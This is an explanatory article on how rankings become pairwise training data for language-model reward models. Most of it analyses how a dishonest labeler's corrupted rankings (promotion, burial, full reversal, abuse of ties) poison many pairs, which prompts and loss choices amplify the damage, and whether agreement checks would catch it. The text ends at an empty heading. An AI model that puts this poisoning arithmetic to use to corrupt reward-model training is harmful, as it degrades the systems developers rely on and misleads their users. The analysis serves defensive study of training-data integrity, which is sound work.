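# How one corrupted ranking becomes many corrupted training pairs in reward model training

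## From a ranking to training pairs

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers use it in place of human judgment because training a chatbot by trial and error takes far more judgments than a team of people could give. They collect a limited number of human judgments, fit the reward model to them, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT this way. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which output labelers would prefer, then used its score as the reward.

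Whoever judges the responses therefore has some influence over the chatbot. Labelers often rank several responses to one prompt, and the training code then splits each ranking into two-way comparisons. One dishonest ranking of nine responses can put as many as 36 wrong comparisons into the training data.

### Why labelers rank

Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, and a bad formula can lead to reward hacking, where a system collects reward without doing the task. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that writing model answers for every possible request is tedious, and that comparing existing answers is much easier. People also struggle to assign numerical scores but can put things in order reliably, according to psychometric research cited by Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback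 in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*.

The simplest comparison has two responses, but longer rankings save labor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that ranking five responses is faster than labeling all ten pairs separately. People can only hold so many options in mind, which limits how long a ranking can be. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, cite a recommendation of no more than seven.

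The gain is smaller than the number of pairs suggests. A ranking of seven responses contains 21 comparisons, but Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017) found in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* that full orderings of k items cut the required sample size by a factor of about k. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, found the same kind of reduction, proportional to the length of the ranking, for finding the best item. So the 21 comparisons are worth something closer to seven, because they overlap. A labeler who has put A above B and B above C must also put A above C.

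### The Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models

The two standard ways of getting scores out of such judgments share an assumption. Each response has a hidden score, and people favor the higher score, though not every time. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, covers the case of two responses. If s(A) and s(B) are their scores, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. A difference of 0 gives A a 50% chance of winning, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. The formula can also be written as exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))), which is often easier to use. In this form, each response has a weight, the exponential of its score, and its chance of winning is its share of the total weight. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible. The Bradley–Terry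 loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded winner.

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to K responses by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best of all K, then the best of the rest, and so on until one response remains. At each step a response's chance is its weight divided by the total weight of the responses still in play. With a, b, c and d for the weights of four responses,

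P(A > B > C > D) = a/(a+b+c+d) × b/(b+c+d) × c/(c+d)

If the scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the three factors are 0.64, 0.67 and 0.73. Their product is 0.31, so an honest labeler returns exactly this order 31% of the time. The Plackett–Luce loss is the negative logarithm of that product.

When K = 2, the second "choice" is from a single response, so only the first factor is left, a/(a+b), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability in either formula, so neither model fixes an absolute scale, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that models trained on rankings learn one.

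The two models also agree on pairs. If we pick any two responses from a longer Plackett–Luce ranking and ignore the rest, the probability that one ranks above the other is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) describes the model in a way that shows why. The labeler adds an independent random error to each response's score, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and sorts the results. Whether A ranks above D therefore depends only on their own scores and errors, not on B or C.

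### Rank-breaking

Rank-breaking means turning rankings into pairs and training on the pairs as if they were independent. The ranking A > B > C > D yields six:

- A beats B
- A beats C
- A beats D
- B beats C
- B beats D
- C beats D

A full ranking of K responses implies K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 1 pair for two responses, 6 for four and 36 for nine. The all-pairs loss is the Bradley–Terry loss summed or averaged over every implied pair. Its gradients with respect to the scores differ somewhat from those of the Plackett–Luce loss.

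Treating the six comparisons as independent distorts the probability of a reversed ranking. With the same scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an honest but error-prone labeler would return the exact reverse, D > C > B > A, about once in 1,300 rankings under Plackett–Luce. If the six comparisons were separate judgments, all six would be reversed only about once in 76,000 tries. The all-pairs loss uses the second figure because it treats one corrupted ranking as six independent errors.

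The method comes from rank aggregation, the problem of merging many people's rankings of products or restaurants into one. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013) used it in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* to fit the Plackett–Luce model faster. The time for each pass of the classical fitting algorithm grew with the cube of the number of items, while the time to read off the pairs grew with the square. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014) extended the idea to other models in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* and worked out which pairs one may keep under Plackett–Luce.

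They tested whether each way of choosing pairs is consistent, meaning that the fitted scores converge to the true ones as the data grow without limit. Using every pair from every full ranking is consistent, but using only neighbors (A–B, B–C, C–D) is inconsistent unless all the true scores are equal. The 2014 paper's exact condition is that the chosen pairs must come in whole blocks, each comparing one position with every position below it.

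Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, proved consistency for the likelihood-based version of the all-pairs fit, the version closest to reward model training. They also showed that the fit picks scores under which each item's expected place, averaged over the rankings that contain it, equals its average place in the data. A dishonest labeler can therefore manipulate the fit by changing the place each response gets. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on a newer reward-modeling method, relies on the same equivalence between the two fits.

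The closest theory for language models is by Zhu and colleagues, who proved that the all-pairs fit and the direct Plackett–Luce fit both converge, and that the direct fit has lower variance when the dataset is large. Their proof assumes a reward that is linear in fixed features, roughly a network in which only the last layer is trained, so it doesn't cover everything developers do. Results in practice are mixed. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) cites work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which rank-breaking used less compute and performed better than the Plackett–Luce fit on the same rankings.

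All of this supposes that people rank the way Plackett–Luce describes. They may not. On 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues found that the all-pairs fit trailed the direct one, and put it down to Plackett–Luce being a poor description of taste in sushi. (Their yardstick was the direct fit's own result on the full data, which tilts the comparison.)

Partial orders are a bigger problem. A labeler gives a partial order by leaving some responses unordered, for instance by naming only the worst. Khetan and Oh explain that extracting every available pair from partial orders and weighting the pairs equally can leave an error that doesn't shrink to zero even with infinite data. To see the size of the bias, suppose three responses A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, so that A should beat C by 4 to 1, and honest labelers supply unlimited rankings.

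| Pairs that enter the data | Odds of A over C in the data |
|---|---|
| All three pairs of each full ranking | 4 to 1 |
| Only neighbors in each full ranking | 2.75 to 1 |
| Labeler names only the worst response, which loses to both others | 5.8 to 1 |

The distortion comes from selection. When labelers name only the worst response, the data compare A with C only if one of them came last, and A very rarely does. Khetan and Oh correct for this by keeping a pair only if every other response is known to rank above or below its winner. In their example, a partial order of six items yields 13 pairs, six of which meet this condition. In a full ranking, every pair meets it, so all of them can be kept.

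These theorems all assume that every ranking is an honest, if noisy, draw from the model, so they don't cover dishonest rankings. If an attacker supplies a fixed share of the rankings, collecting more data also brings in more of the attacker's rankings, and the scores converge to the wrong values.

### The attacker and the damage

Here the attacker is a labeler or someone who controls a labeler's account. The attacker receives a prompt and K responses already written by language models, and ranks the responses from best to worst. The attacker cannot write or edit responses, so they cannot plant a trigger phrase in one. The ranking must also be valid, with each response in exactly one place.

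That last rule limits which combinations of pairwise preferences a ranking can produce. Six pairs with two possible directions each make 64 combinations, but four responses have only 24 orderings. The other 40 combinations contain a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can express. A dishonest labeler who judged the six pairs one at a time could choose any of the 64, but one who ranks the responses cannot reverse A and C without also changing another pair if B is between them.

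A flipped pair is an implied pair whose order is reversed from the honest ranking, the one this labeler would have given in good faith. The number of flipped pairs is called the Kendall distance between the corrupted and honest rankings. It runs from 0 for identical rankings to K(K−1)/2 for a full reversal. Swapping B and C in A > B > C > D gives a distance of 1, and reversing the whole ranking gives 6. Many papers instead report the Kendall correlation, which is 1 minus twice the share of flipped pairs. It is 0.67 for the swap and −1 for the reversal.

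This measure calls for caution because honest labelers also differ from the true order of quality. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an honest ranking gets about 1.1 of its six pairs wrong on average. These errors are noise rather than poison, but nobody can tell the two apart in real data because dishonest labelers don't record the ranking they would have given honestly.

Kendall distance also doesn't measure how far apart the responses are in quality. Swapping two adjacent responses corrupts one pair, whether they are nearly equal or one is good and the other harmful. Alovisetti and colleagues object to the measure for this reason and propose a standard that accepts a wrong order only when the two scores are within a set tolerance. Kendall distance is still the right tool for counting corrupted training pairs, but it is a crude measure of harm to the reward model.

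The poison rate is the share of the training data that an attacker has corrupted. This definition is incomplete without a unit. One bad ranking could count as a single corrupted example, as all the comparisons that the training code derives from it, or as only the comparisons the attacker flipped. Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 rankings of four responses each, which yield 6,000 pairs, and one labeler reverses one ranking. That corrupts 1 ranking in 1,000 and flips 6 pairs in 6,000, so the rate is 0.1% either way. If the labeler had swapped only B and C, the rate would still be 1 in 1,000 for rankings, but 1 in 6,000 for flipped pairs.

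## One corrupted ranking, counted pair by pair

A labeler whose honest ranking is A > B > C > D could submit 23 other orders. Three of them flip one pair, one flips all six, and the most common number of flipped pairs is three.

### Four responses

Each ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a pair is flipped if the submitted ranking orders it differently from the honest one. If the honest ranking is A > B > C > D and the attacker moves D to the top (D > A > B > C), D wrongly beats A, B and C, which flips three pairs. The other three pairs stay correct because A, B and C keep their order. Moving A to the bottom instead (B > C > D > A) also flips three pairs, the ones A should have won.

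The table also lists how many pairs each response wins in the submitted ranking. The first-place response always wins three pairs and the last-place response wins none.

| Submitted order | Flipped pairs | A's wins | B's wins | C's wins | D's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C > D (honest) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A > C > B > D (adjacent swap) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| D > A > B > C (promotion) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
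| B > C > D > A (burial) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D > B > C > A (A and D trade places) | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| D > C > B > A (full reversal) | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Promotion and burial each flip three pairs. The promotion gives D three undeserved wins and takes one win from every other response. The burial takes three wins from A and gives one to every other response. *Approximation Algorithms for Campaign Management* (Elkind and Faliszewski, 2010) counts gains and losses in a similar way for elections in which each place on the ballot earns points. When a candidate climbs one place, it gains exactly as many points as the candidate it overtakes loses, and nobody else's score changes.

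The full reversal flips twice as many pairs as the promotion, yet D gets three wins either way. The three extra flips only rearrange A, B and C, and they help C, D's nearest rival. D finishes three wins ahead of C after the promotion but only one ahead after the reversal. These totals matter because, as Han and Xu showed, the all-pairs fit matches each item's average place, so an attacker who wants to raise one response has little reason to reverse the whole ranking.

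Flips can also cancel in a response's win total. When A and D trade places, B wrongly loses to D and wrongly beats A, so its total stays at two. C's total stays at one for the same reason. Five of the six pairs are wrong, but only A and D have the wrong number of wins.

### Longer rankings

Moving a response up or down the list flips one pair for each response it passes. Moving it from one end to the other flips K−1 of the ranking's K(K−1)/2 pairs, or 2/K of them.

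If the attacker moves m responses, the other K−m keep their order, and so do the (K−m)(K−m−1)/2 pairs among them. The number of flipped pairs is therefore at most

K(K−1)/2 − (K−m)(K−m−1)/2

For m = 1 this gives K−1, and for m = 2 it gives 2K−3. To reach the maximum, the attacker has to pick responses from the ends of the list, move each past all the unmoved ones, and reverse the order of the moved ones among themselves. Moving a response from the middle flips fewer pairs, because it starts below some of the unmoved responses and above others, and no new position can reverse its order with all of them.

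| Change to the ranking | K = 4 | K = 7 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the ranking | 6 | 21 | 36 |
| Adjacent swap | 1 (17%) | 1 (5%) | 1 (3%) |
| One response moved across the list | 3 (50%) | 6 (29%) | 8 (22%) |
| Two responses moved, at most | 5 (83%) | 11 (52%) | 15 (42%) |
| Three responses moved, at most | 6 (100%) | 15 (71%) | 21 (58%) |
| Random order, on average | 3 (50%) | 10.5 (50%) | 18 (50%) |
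| Full reversal | 6 (100%) | 21 (100%) | 36 (100%) |

As the list gets longer, a promotion flips more pairs but a smaller share of them. With nine responses, it flips fewer than half as many pairs as a random order from a lazy labeler. But errors from random orders tend to cancel over many rankings because they don't favor any response, while an attacker who keeps promoting the same kind of response pushes the reward model in the same direction every time.

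The labeler can also be a model. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) ranked three, four or five camera frames of a robot arm by its progress on a task. One version of the training code split these rankings into three, six or ten pairs, respectively. If the model had put the frame showing the least progress first and left the rest in order, that single mistake would have flipped two, three or four pairs.

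### Flips the attacker can't avoid

Since a ranking can't contain a loop, the attacker can't reverse A and D and leave the other five pairs alone.

Reversing the responses at ranks a and b, with a above b, flips at least b−a pairs. Take any response X between the two. In the honest ranking, the upper response beats X and X beats the lower one. If neither result changed, the upper response would still rank above the lower one, so at least one of the two results must flip. This holds for each of the b−a−1 responses in between, and the target pair itself brings the total to at least b−a.

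For A and D the minimum is three, and three different orders achieve it:

- D > A > B > C, where D also passes B and C
- B > C > D > A, where A also falls below B and C
- B > D > A > C, where A falls below B, and D passes C

The attacker can therefore choose which responses the side effects involve, but can't avoid side effects. Swapping the two responses is wasteful because it flips 2(b−a)−1 pairs, or five in this case.

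Voting theorists study the same constraint as a problem about bribery. In *Swap Bribery*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2009) imagine a briber who pays a voter for each swap of two neighboring candidates on the ballot. They don't let the briber swap distant candidates in one step, because that would also change how both compare with every candidate between them. They proved that the cheapest way to turn one ballot into another is to swap once each pair that the ballots order differently, and no other pair. The Kendall distance between two rankings is therefore also the smallest number of neighbor swaps that turns one into the other. Promoting D takes three swaps, as D passes C, then B, then A. Elkind and colleagues use the term "shift bribery" for this kind of promotion, where the briber only moves a favored candidate upward.

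*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) describes a briber with more freedom. Each voter has a table of pairwise preferences, which may contain loops, and the briber pays to flip one entry at a time. An attacker who labels pairs separately has the same freedom and can reverse the order of the best and worst of nine responses with one flip, while an attacker who submits a ranking needs at least eight.

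The constraint tightens quickly as lists grow. Seven responses form 21 pairs, so there are about 2.1 million combinations of pairwise results but only 5,040 orders. Nine responses have about 69 billion combinations and 362,880 orders.

This makes an attack less precise, but probably not much harder to plan, because an attacker with one ranking of nine responses can have a computer try every order. Elkind and colleagues found that working out the cheapest bribe is computationally hard under many voting rules. They suggest this is because a proper order must be submitted, since fast methods exist for several versions of the problem without that requirement. Their hardness results, however, rely on the number of candidates growing without limit.

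Rankings also make the attack somewhat harder to detect. If an attacker labels pairs separately and reverses only A and D, the labels contain a loop, which a developer could look for. A dishonest ranking never contains a loop. The code in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* discards any answer that isn't a valid ranking, but every attack in the tables above would pass that check.

### The share of wrong pairs

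One dishonest ranking of nine responses can produce 36 wrong pairs. Splitting the rankings doesn't change the attacker's share of the data, because each honest ranking also splits into 36 pairs.

Suppose a dataset has N rankings of K responses, and the attacker has corrupted a fraction f of them, each with Kendall distance d. The corrupted rankings contain f × N × d flipped pairs, out of N × K(K−1)/2 pairs in total. N cancels, which leaves

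share of pairs flipped = share of rankings corrupted × (Kendall distance ÷ pairs per ranking)

If the distances vary, d is their average over the corrupted rankings. The part in parentheses is at most 1, and it equals 1 only for a full reversal, so the share of flipped pairs is never larger than the share of corrupted rankings and is usually smaller. If an attacker corrupts 1% of the rankings by promotion, this flips 0.5% of the pairs when each ranking has four responses and 0.22% when each has nine.

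Splitting does multiply the number of wrong pairs per dishonest act, where an act is one submitted judgment. Suppose a developer wants 36,000 training pairs and an attacker wants 1% of them, or 360, to be wrong. The next table shows how many dishonest acts this takes, both as a count and as a share of all the labeling.

| How the developer collects 36,000 pairs | Acts needed, by full reversal | Acts needed, by promotion |
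|---|---|---|
| 36,000 separate comparisons | 360 (1%) | 360 (1%) |
| 6,000 rankings of four | 60 (1%) | 120 (2%) |
| 1,000 rankings of nine | 10 (1%) | 45 (4.5%) |

Long rankings help an attacker who is limited by the number of submissions, but not one who is limited to a share of the work. A labeler who does 1% of the work can corrupt at most 1% of the pairs under any of the three plans. But someone who can submit only ten dishonest judgments before losing access can corrupt 360 pairs in the last plan and ten in the first. The last plan is also the cheapest for the developer because it needs the fewest submissions, which is why each submission has so much influence.

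The 36 wrong pairs from one reversed ranking shouldn't count as 36 separate pieces of evidence. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) presents a test of whether two groups of people have different preferences. The test shuffles the data between the groups many times and checks whether the real difference is unusually large compared with the shuffled ones. When the data are rankings, it shuffles whole rankings rather than pairs, because the pairs from one ranking aren't necessarily independent.

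The share of wrong pairs can rise above the share of corrupted rankings when the lists have different lengths. The formula then becomes

share of pairs flipped = share of records corrupted × (average flips per corrupted record ÷ average pairs per record)

A record is one submitted judgment, whatever its length. The second factor is greater than 1 when a typical corrupted record has more flipped pairs than a typical record has pairs. This requires the corrupted rankings to be longer than average, so an attacker who can choose prompts should pick those with the most responses. The effect is strongest when a dataset mixes rankings with single comparisons. A single comparison is a ranking of two and adds only one pair, so even a promotion in a long ranking flips more pairs than several single comparisons contribute.

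These figures count every pair equally, but a training loss may weight pairs differently, and the developer may not train on every pair.

### Other ways of breaking a ranking

Developers can take fewer pairs from each ranking, and their choice changes how much damage a given attack does. Here, a pair is wrong if the training code takes it from the submitted ranking and the honest ranking would reverse it.

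Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, compared three choices for a reward model that judges role-play dialogue. Annotators ranked five candidate replies, and the researchers turned the rankings into pairs by

- taking all ten pairs
- taking only the four pairs of neighbors
- comparing the best reply with every other and the worst reply with every other, which makes seven pairs

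If a dishonest annotator had moved the worst reply to first place, four of the ten pairs would have been wrong under the all-pairs scheme (40%), one of four under the neighbors-only scheme (25%), and four of seven under the best-and-worst scheme (57%). Moving the best reply to last place would have given the same three results.

The best-and-worst scheme does badly here because it relies on comparisons with the best and worst replies, and a dishonest annotator chooses which replies those are. Ding and colleagues describe these comparisons as the ones on which annotators agree most. That is a good reason to rely on them when mistakes are honest, since few people confuse the best reply with the worst by accident.

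Another option is to compare only the top response with each of the others. This suits data in which people pick a winner and don't rank the rest, and Saha and Gopalan use it to turn such choices into pairwise win counts. A promotion makes all K−1 pairs wrong under this scheme, because the wrong response is on top. After a burial, only one pair is wrong, because the runner-up in the honest ranking moves into first place and is better than every other response except the buried one.

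We can see the reason for this difference by sorting a ranking's pairs into the blocks described earlier, the first of which compares the top response with every response below it. Promoting a response to the top puts all the wrong pairs in the first block. Burying a response at the bottom puts one wrong pair in each block, because every other response now wrongly beats it.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues analyze schemes that keep only some of the blocks. Keeping the first three blocks of a ranking of nine gives 21 pairs, of which a promotion corrupts eight and a burial corrupts three. Keeping only the pairs among the bottom five places gives ten pairs, and a promotion to the top corrupts none of them. The promoted response still benefits, because the data no longer include the losses it should have had to the other responses near the bottom.

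A developer can also split the responses into separate pairs and compare only within each pair. Rastogi and colleagues call this disjoint breaking. One version pairs the responses at random and leaves one out if the number is odd, so nine responses give four pairs. Rastogi and colleagues use disjoint breaking because pairs with no response in common are independent under the Plackett–Luce model.

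Disjoint breaking limits the number of wrong pairs but leaves their expected share the same as with all pairs. A promotion can spoil at most one pair, since the promoted response is in only one. A full reversal of nine responses can spoil at most four pairs, instead of 36. The expected share doesn't change because random pairing discards right and wrong pairs at the same rate. For a promotion, that share is 2/K.

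The smallest scheme keeps one pair, the top-ranked response against the bottom-ranked one. Moving the worst response to the top corrupts this pair, and so does moving the best response to the bottom. Changes in the middle of the ranking don't affect it.

Here are the counts for nine responses. The last column shows whether the scheme is consistent when honest labelers' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model.

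| Pairs taken from a ranking of nine | Number of pairs | Wrong after a promotion | Wrong after a burial | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 36 | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Top against each other response | 8 | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| Best and worst, each against every other | 15 | 8 | 8 | No |
| Neighbors only | 8 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Random disjoint pairs | 4 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | Yes |
| Best against worst | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

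### The price of taking fewer pairs

Pairing only neighbors in the ranking yields as many pairs as the top-against-each scheme, and a promotion makes one of them wrong instead of eight. But the resulting scores are biased even when nobody cheats.

Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, proved that the same whole-block rule determines which schemes are consistent for likelihood-based fits of the Plackett–Luce model. All the pairs within a block must have the same weight, though weights can differ between blocks. Taking neighbors fails because it keeps only one pair from each block. Best-and-worst fails when there are four or more responses, because it compares the runner-up with the worst response but not with those in between. Random disjoint pairing is consistent for a different reason. It chooses the pairs without using the ranking, so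 it can't favor any particular result.

The proof also rules out best-against-worst. In the earlier example of three responses with weights 4, 2 and 1, A should beat C by 4 to 1. But this scheme compares A with C only when one of them comes first and the other last. The order A > B > C has a probability of 8/21 and C > B > A has a probability of 1/21, so A beats C by 8 to 1 in the resulting data, twice the true odds. Comparing only neighbors errs in the other direction, as the earlier table showed.

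In simulations with up to 1,000 rankings of ten items, Azari Soufiani and colleagues found that the neighbor-only fit was less accurate than both the all-pairs fit and the direct Plackett–Luce fit. When they kept the first k blocks instead, accuracy and running time both increased with k. A developer who drops blocks to limit the damage from promotions would therefore lose some accuracy on honest data.

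The neighbor-only scheme's low count of wrong pairs also understates the damage. After the promotion D > A > B > C, the training code takes three pairs: D beats A, A beats B, and B beats C. Only the first is wrong, but any scores that agree with all three reproduce the attacker's entire ranking. The two correct pairs help the attacker because they place B and C below A, which the first pair places below D. Ding and colleagues rely on this chaining to recover a whole ranking from its neighboring pairs, and it works equally well when the ranking is corrupted.

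The gap can be much larger in a longer list. Suppose an attacker takes a ranking of nine responses and moves the bottom four above the top five, keeping the order within each group. This flips 20 of the 36 pairs, but only one of the eight neighbor pairs is wrong.

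## InstructGPT: rankings of four to nine responses

InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, is the historical precedent for training a reward model on long rankings. An earlier OpenAI project on summarization had asked people to compare two outputs at a time. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine responses at once to collect comparisons faster.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to do the labeling. The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts. Customers submitted 26,584 of these and labelers wrote the other 6,623, so a dishonest labeler could also have picked the topics of some prompts. The set would contain about 199,000 pairs if every ranking had four responses, and about 1.2 million if every ranking had nine.

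The reward model trained on this data once, in batches of 64 prompts. Each batch had up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 pairs. This took about 520 updates to the model's parameters.

### Keeping a ranking's pairs together

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from the rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfit within a single pass. It learned the training comparisons too closely and did worse on new ones.

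The InstructGPT paper attributes the reward model's overfitting on shuffled pairs to repetition. In a ranking of K responses, each response appears in K−1 pairs, so shuffling the pairs can spread it over K−1 separate updates. With nine responses, the model can see the same text in eight updates during one pass, which is much like making eight passes over it. This model overfit quickly when trained for more than one pass.

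The remedy was to treat all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element and divide their total loss by the number of pairs, K(K−1)/2. Each response then enters only one update. This also takes less compute, because the network scores each response once rather than once for every pair. Accuracy on held-out comparisons improved.

The division also keeps prompts with more responses from dominating the loss just because they generate more pairs, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026).

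These choices affect how much influence a corrupted ranking has. Every pair has a weight of 1 in the first two rows of this table, while every ranking has a weight of 1 in the last row.

| Treatment of the pairs | Wrong weight after a promotion, K = 4 | Promotion, K = 9 | Full reversal, K = 4 | Full reversal, K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 3, over up to 3 updates | 8, over up to 8 updates | 6, over up to 6 updates | 36, over up to 36 updates |
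| Grouped and summed | 3, in one update | 8, in one update | 6, in one update | 36, in one update |
| Grouped and averaged | 0.50, in one update | 0.22, in one update | 1, in one update | 1, in one update |

Shuffling the comparisons gives the model the most chances to memorize the corruption. A response moved from last place to first among nine is labeled the better one in all eight of its comparisons, so every update that includes it raises its score. It's less clear that the model would also learn to prefer similar responses, since it can memorize one response without learning anything general from it.

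Grouping each ranking's pairs and summing their losses avoids the repetition but gives longer rankings more influence. Suppose a batch contains one reversed ranking of nine responses and 63 uncorrupted rankings of four. The reversed ranking supplies 36 of the 414 pairs, or 8.7% of the weight. If the losses are averaged within each ranking instead, its share is 1/64, or 1.6%.

When averaging gives every ranking equal weight, a promotion affects 2/K of a ranking's weight because it flips 2/K of the pairs. A promotion therefore has more effect in a list of four than in a list of nine, which reverses the earlier advice that an attacker should pick the prompts with the most responses. With this averaging, list length makes no difference to an attacker who reverses whole rankings.

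### Whether to keep the inferable pairs

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, dealt with overfitting by removing pairs. They asked scientists to rate five AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers, turned each person's ratings into a ranking, and trained a reward model on the resulting pairs.

Including the pairs that follow from others (A beats C, given that A beats B and B beats C) led to severe overfitting. The model got nearly 90% of the training pairs right but fewer than 60% of the test pairs. The researchers therefore kept only the four consecutive pairs from each ranking of five.

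The gap between 90% and 60% probably overstates the harm. The test set also left out inferable pairs, which tend to be easier because their hypotheses are further apart in the ranking. In one comparison, the same base model trained only on consecutive pairs peaked at about 61.5% on test pairs, so dropping the other pairs seems to have gained only a few points.

Ding and colleagues had the opposite problem with their role-play rankings, which also had five responses each. Training on neighboring pairs alone did not converge reliably. Training on all ten pairs improved the model for two passes, but it got slightly worse in the third, which they suggest may be due to noisy annotations. The decline also fits what OpenAI saw with repeated passes.

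OpenAI kept all the inferable pairs and stopped the overfitting by grouping them and making a single pass, so the results don't show that such pairs are harmful in themselves. Grouping also helps a developer worried about dishonest labelers, because it limits each ranking's weight without the bias that comes from training only on neighboring responses.

### Ties

The flip counts so far assume that rankings have no ties. OpenAI's labeling interface encouraged labelers to tie responses of similar quality, and the training code dropped the tied pairs. A tie among t responses removes t(t−1)/2 pairs, so a ranking that ties all nine responses contributes no training pairs.

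An attacker can also use ties. If the attacker ranks the worst of nine responses first and ties the other eight, this removes the 28 correct pairs among the tied responses and leaves only eight pairs, all of them wrong.

The damage then depends on how the code averages the loss. The published formula divides by K(K−1)/2, which is 36 for nine responses. If the code still divides by 36 when ties have removed some pairs, the wrong pairs together get 8/36 of the ranking's weight, the same as in an ordinary promotion. If it divides by the number of remaining pairs, they get the ranking's full weight.

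Another method keeps tied pairs and trains the model to score both responses equally. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) credits this to Nakano and colleagues, who averaged the log-probabilities of the two possible orderings. A false tie then counts as half a correct pair and half a flipped one.

| Treatment of ties | Wrong weight, K = 4 | Wrong weight, K = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop tied pairs, divide by K(K−1)/2 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
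| Keep tied pairs as even preferences | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Drop tied pairs, divide by the pairs left | 1 | 1 |

All three rows describe the same attack, with the worst response ranked first and the rest tied. A developer who allows ties should therefore keep the original denominator, or at least look closely at rankings with one winner and a large tie below it.

### One dishonest labeler in forty

If 40 labelers share 33,000 rankings equally and one of them is dishonest, that person (2.5% of the workforce) supplies 825 rankings. Those rankings contain 4,950 pairs if each covers four responses and 29,700 if each covers nine.

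| What the labeler does in every ranking | Wrong pairs, all lists of four | Wrong pairs, all lists of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses the order | 4,950 (2.5% of all pairs) | 29,700 (2.5%) |
| Promotes the worst response to first place | 2,475 (1.25%) | 6,600 (0.56%) |

Since all the lists in each column have the same length, the percentages are also the wrong pairs' share of the averaged loss.

If the order of prompts is random, about four in five batches would contain at least one corrupted ranking from this labeler. But a typical batch would have only one or two among its 64 rankings, so the uncorrupted rankings would outweigh them in nearly every update. The attacker therefore has to corrupt rankings consistently, for instance by always promoting responses with the same flaw.

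### Whether agreement checks would notice

OpenAI tested labelers before hiring them. Candidates ranked several responses to each prompt, and researchers compared these rankings with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. An attacker could pass by ranking honestly until the test was over.

Labelers who produced training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, plus or minus 1.5 points. We can treat this as the chance that two honest labelers order a pair the same way. Suppose an attacker flips a share q of the pairs, independently of honest disagreement. The attacker then agrees with an honest labeler when the two would have agreed and the attacker left the pair alone, or when they would have disagreed and the attacker flipped it.

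agreement = 0.726 × (1 − q) + 0.274 × q

If every ranking of nine contains a promotion, q is 0.22 and agreement falls to about 63%. With a promotion in every ranking of four, q is 0.5 and agreement falls to 50%, no better than guessing. Reversing every ranking lowers agreement to 27%.

The independence assumption probably favors the attacker, because a promotion flips the comparisons between the worst response and the best ones, on which honest labelers rarely disagree. In the earlier example of four responses with scores 3, 2, 1 and 0, two honest labelers agree on 72% of the pairs, close to OpenAI's figure. A labeler who always puts the worst response first and ranks the other three honestly would agree with an honest labeler on only 41%.

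So a developer who measures each labeler separately should catch someone who cheats in every ranking. With 80 independent pairs, a drop in agreement from 73% to 63% is about two standard errors. Twenty rankings of nine responses would supply enough pairs if a second person ranked the same responses, since each ranking yields four pairs with no response in common. A drop that large justifies a closer look but doesn't prove cheating, because about one honest labeler in 40 would fall that low by chance.

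The team's average agreement rate wouldn't reveal the attacker, because one labeler in 40 takes part in only 5% of the possible pairs of labelers. The average would drop by half a point with lists of nine and by 1.1 points with lists of four, both within the reported margin of 1.5 points.

A reward model can also be used to check a labeler's rankings. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups, and predicted the fifth group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy. By the same arithmetic, accuracy on an attacker who promotes a response in every ranking of nine would be about 61%. This check covers all 825 of the attacker's rankings without anyone having to rank the responses again, but it may also flag honest labelers with unusual preferences.

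#### When only a few rankings are corrupt

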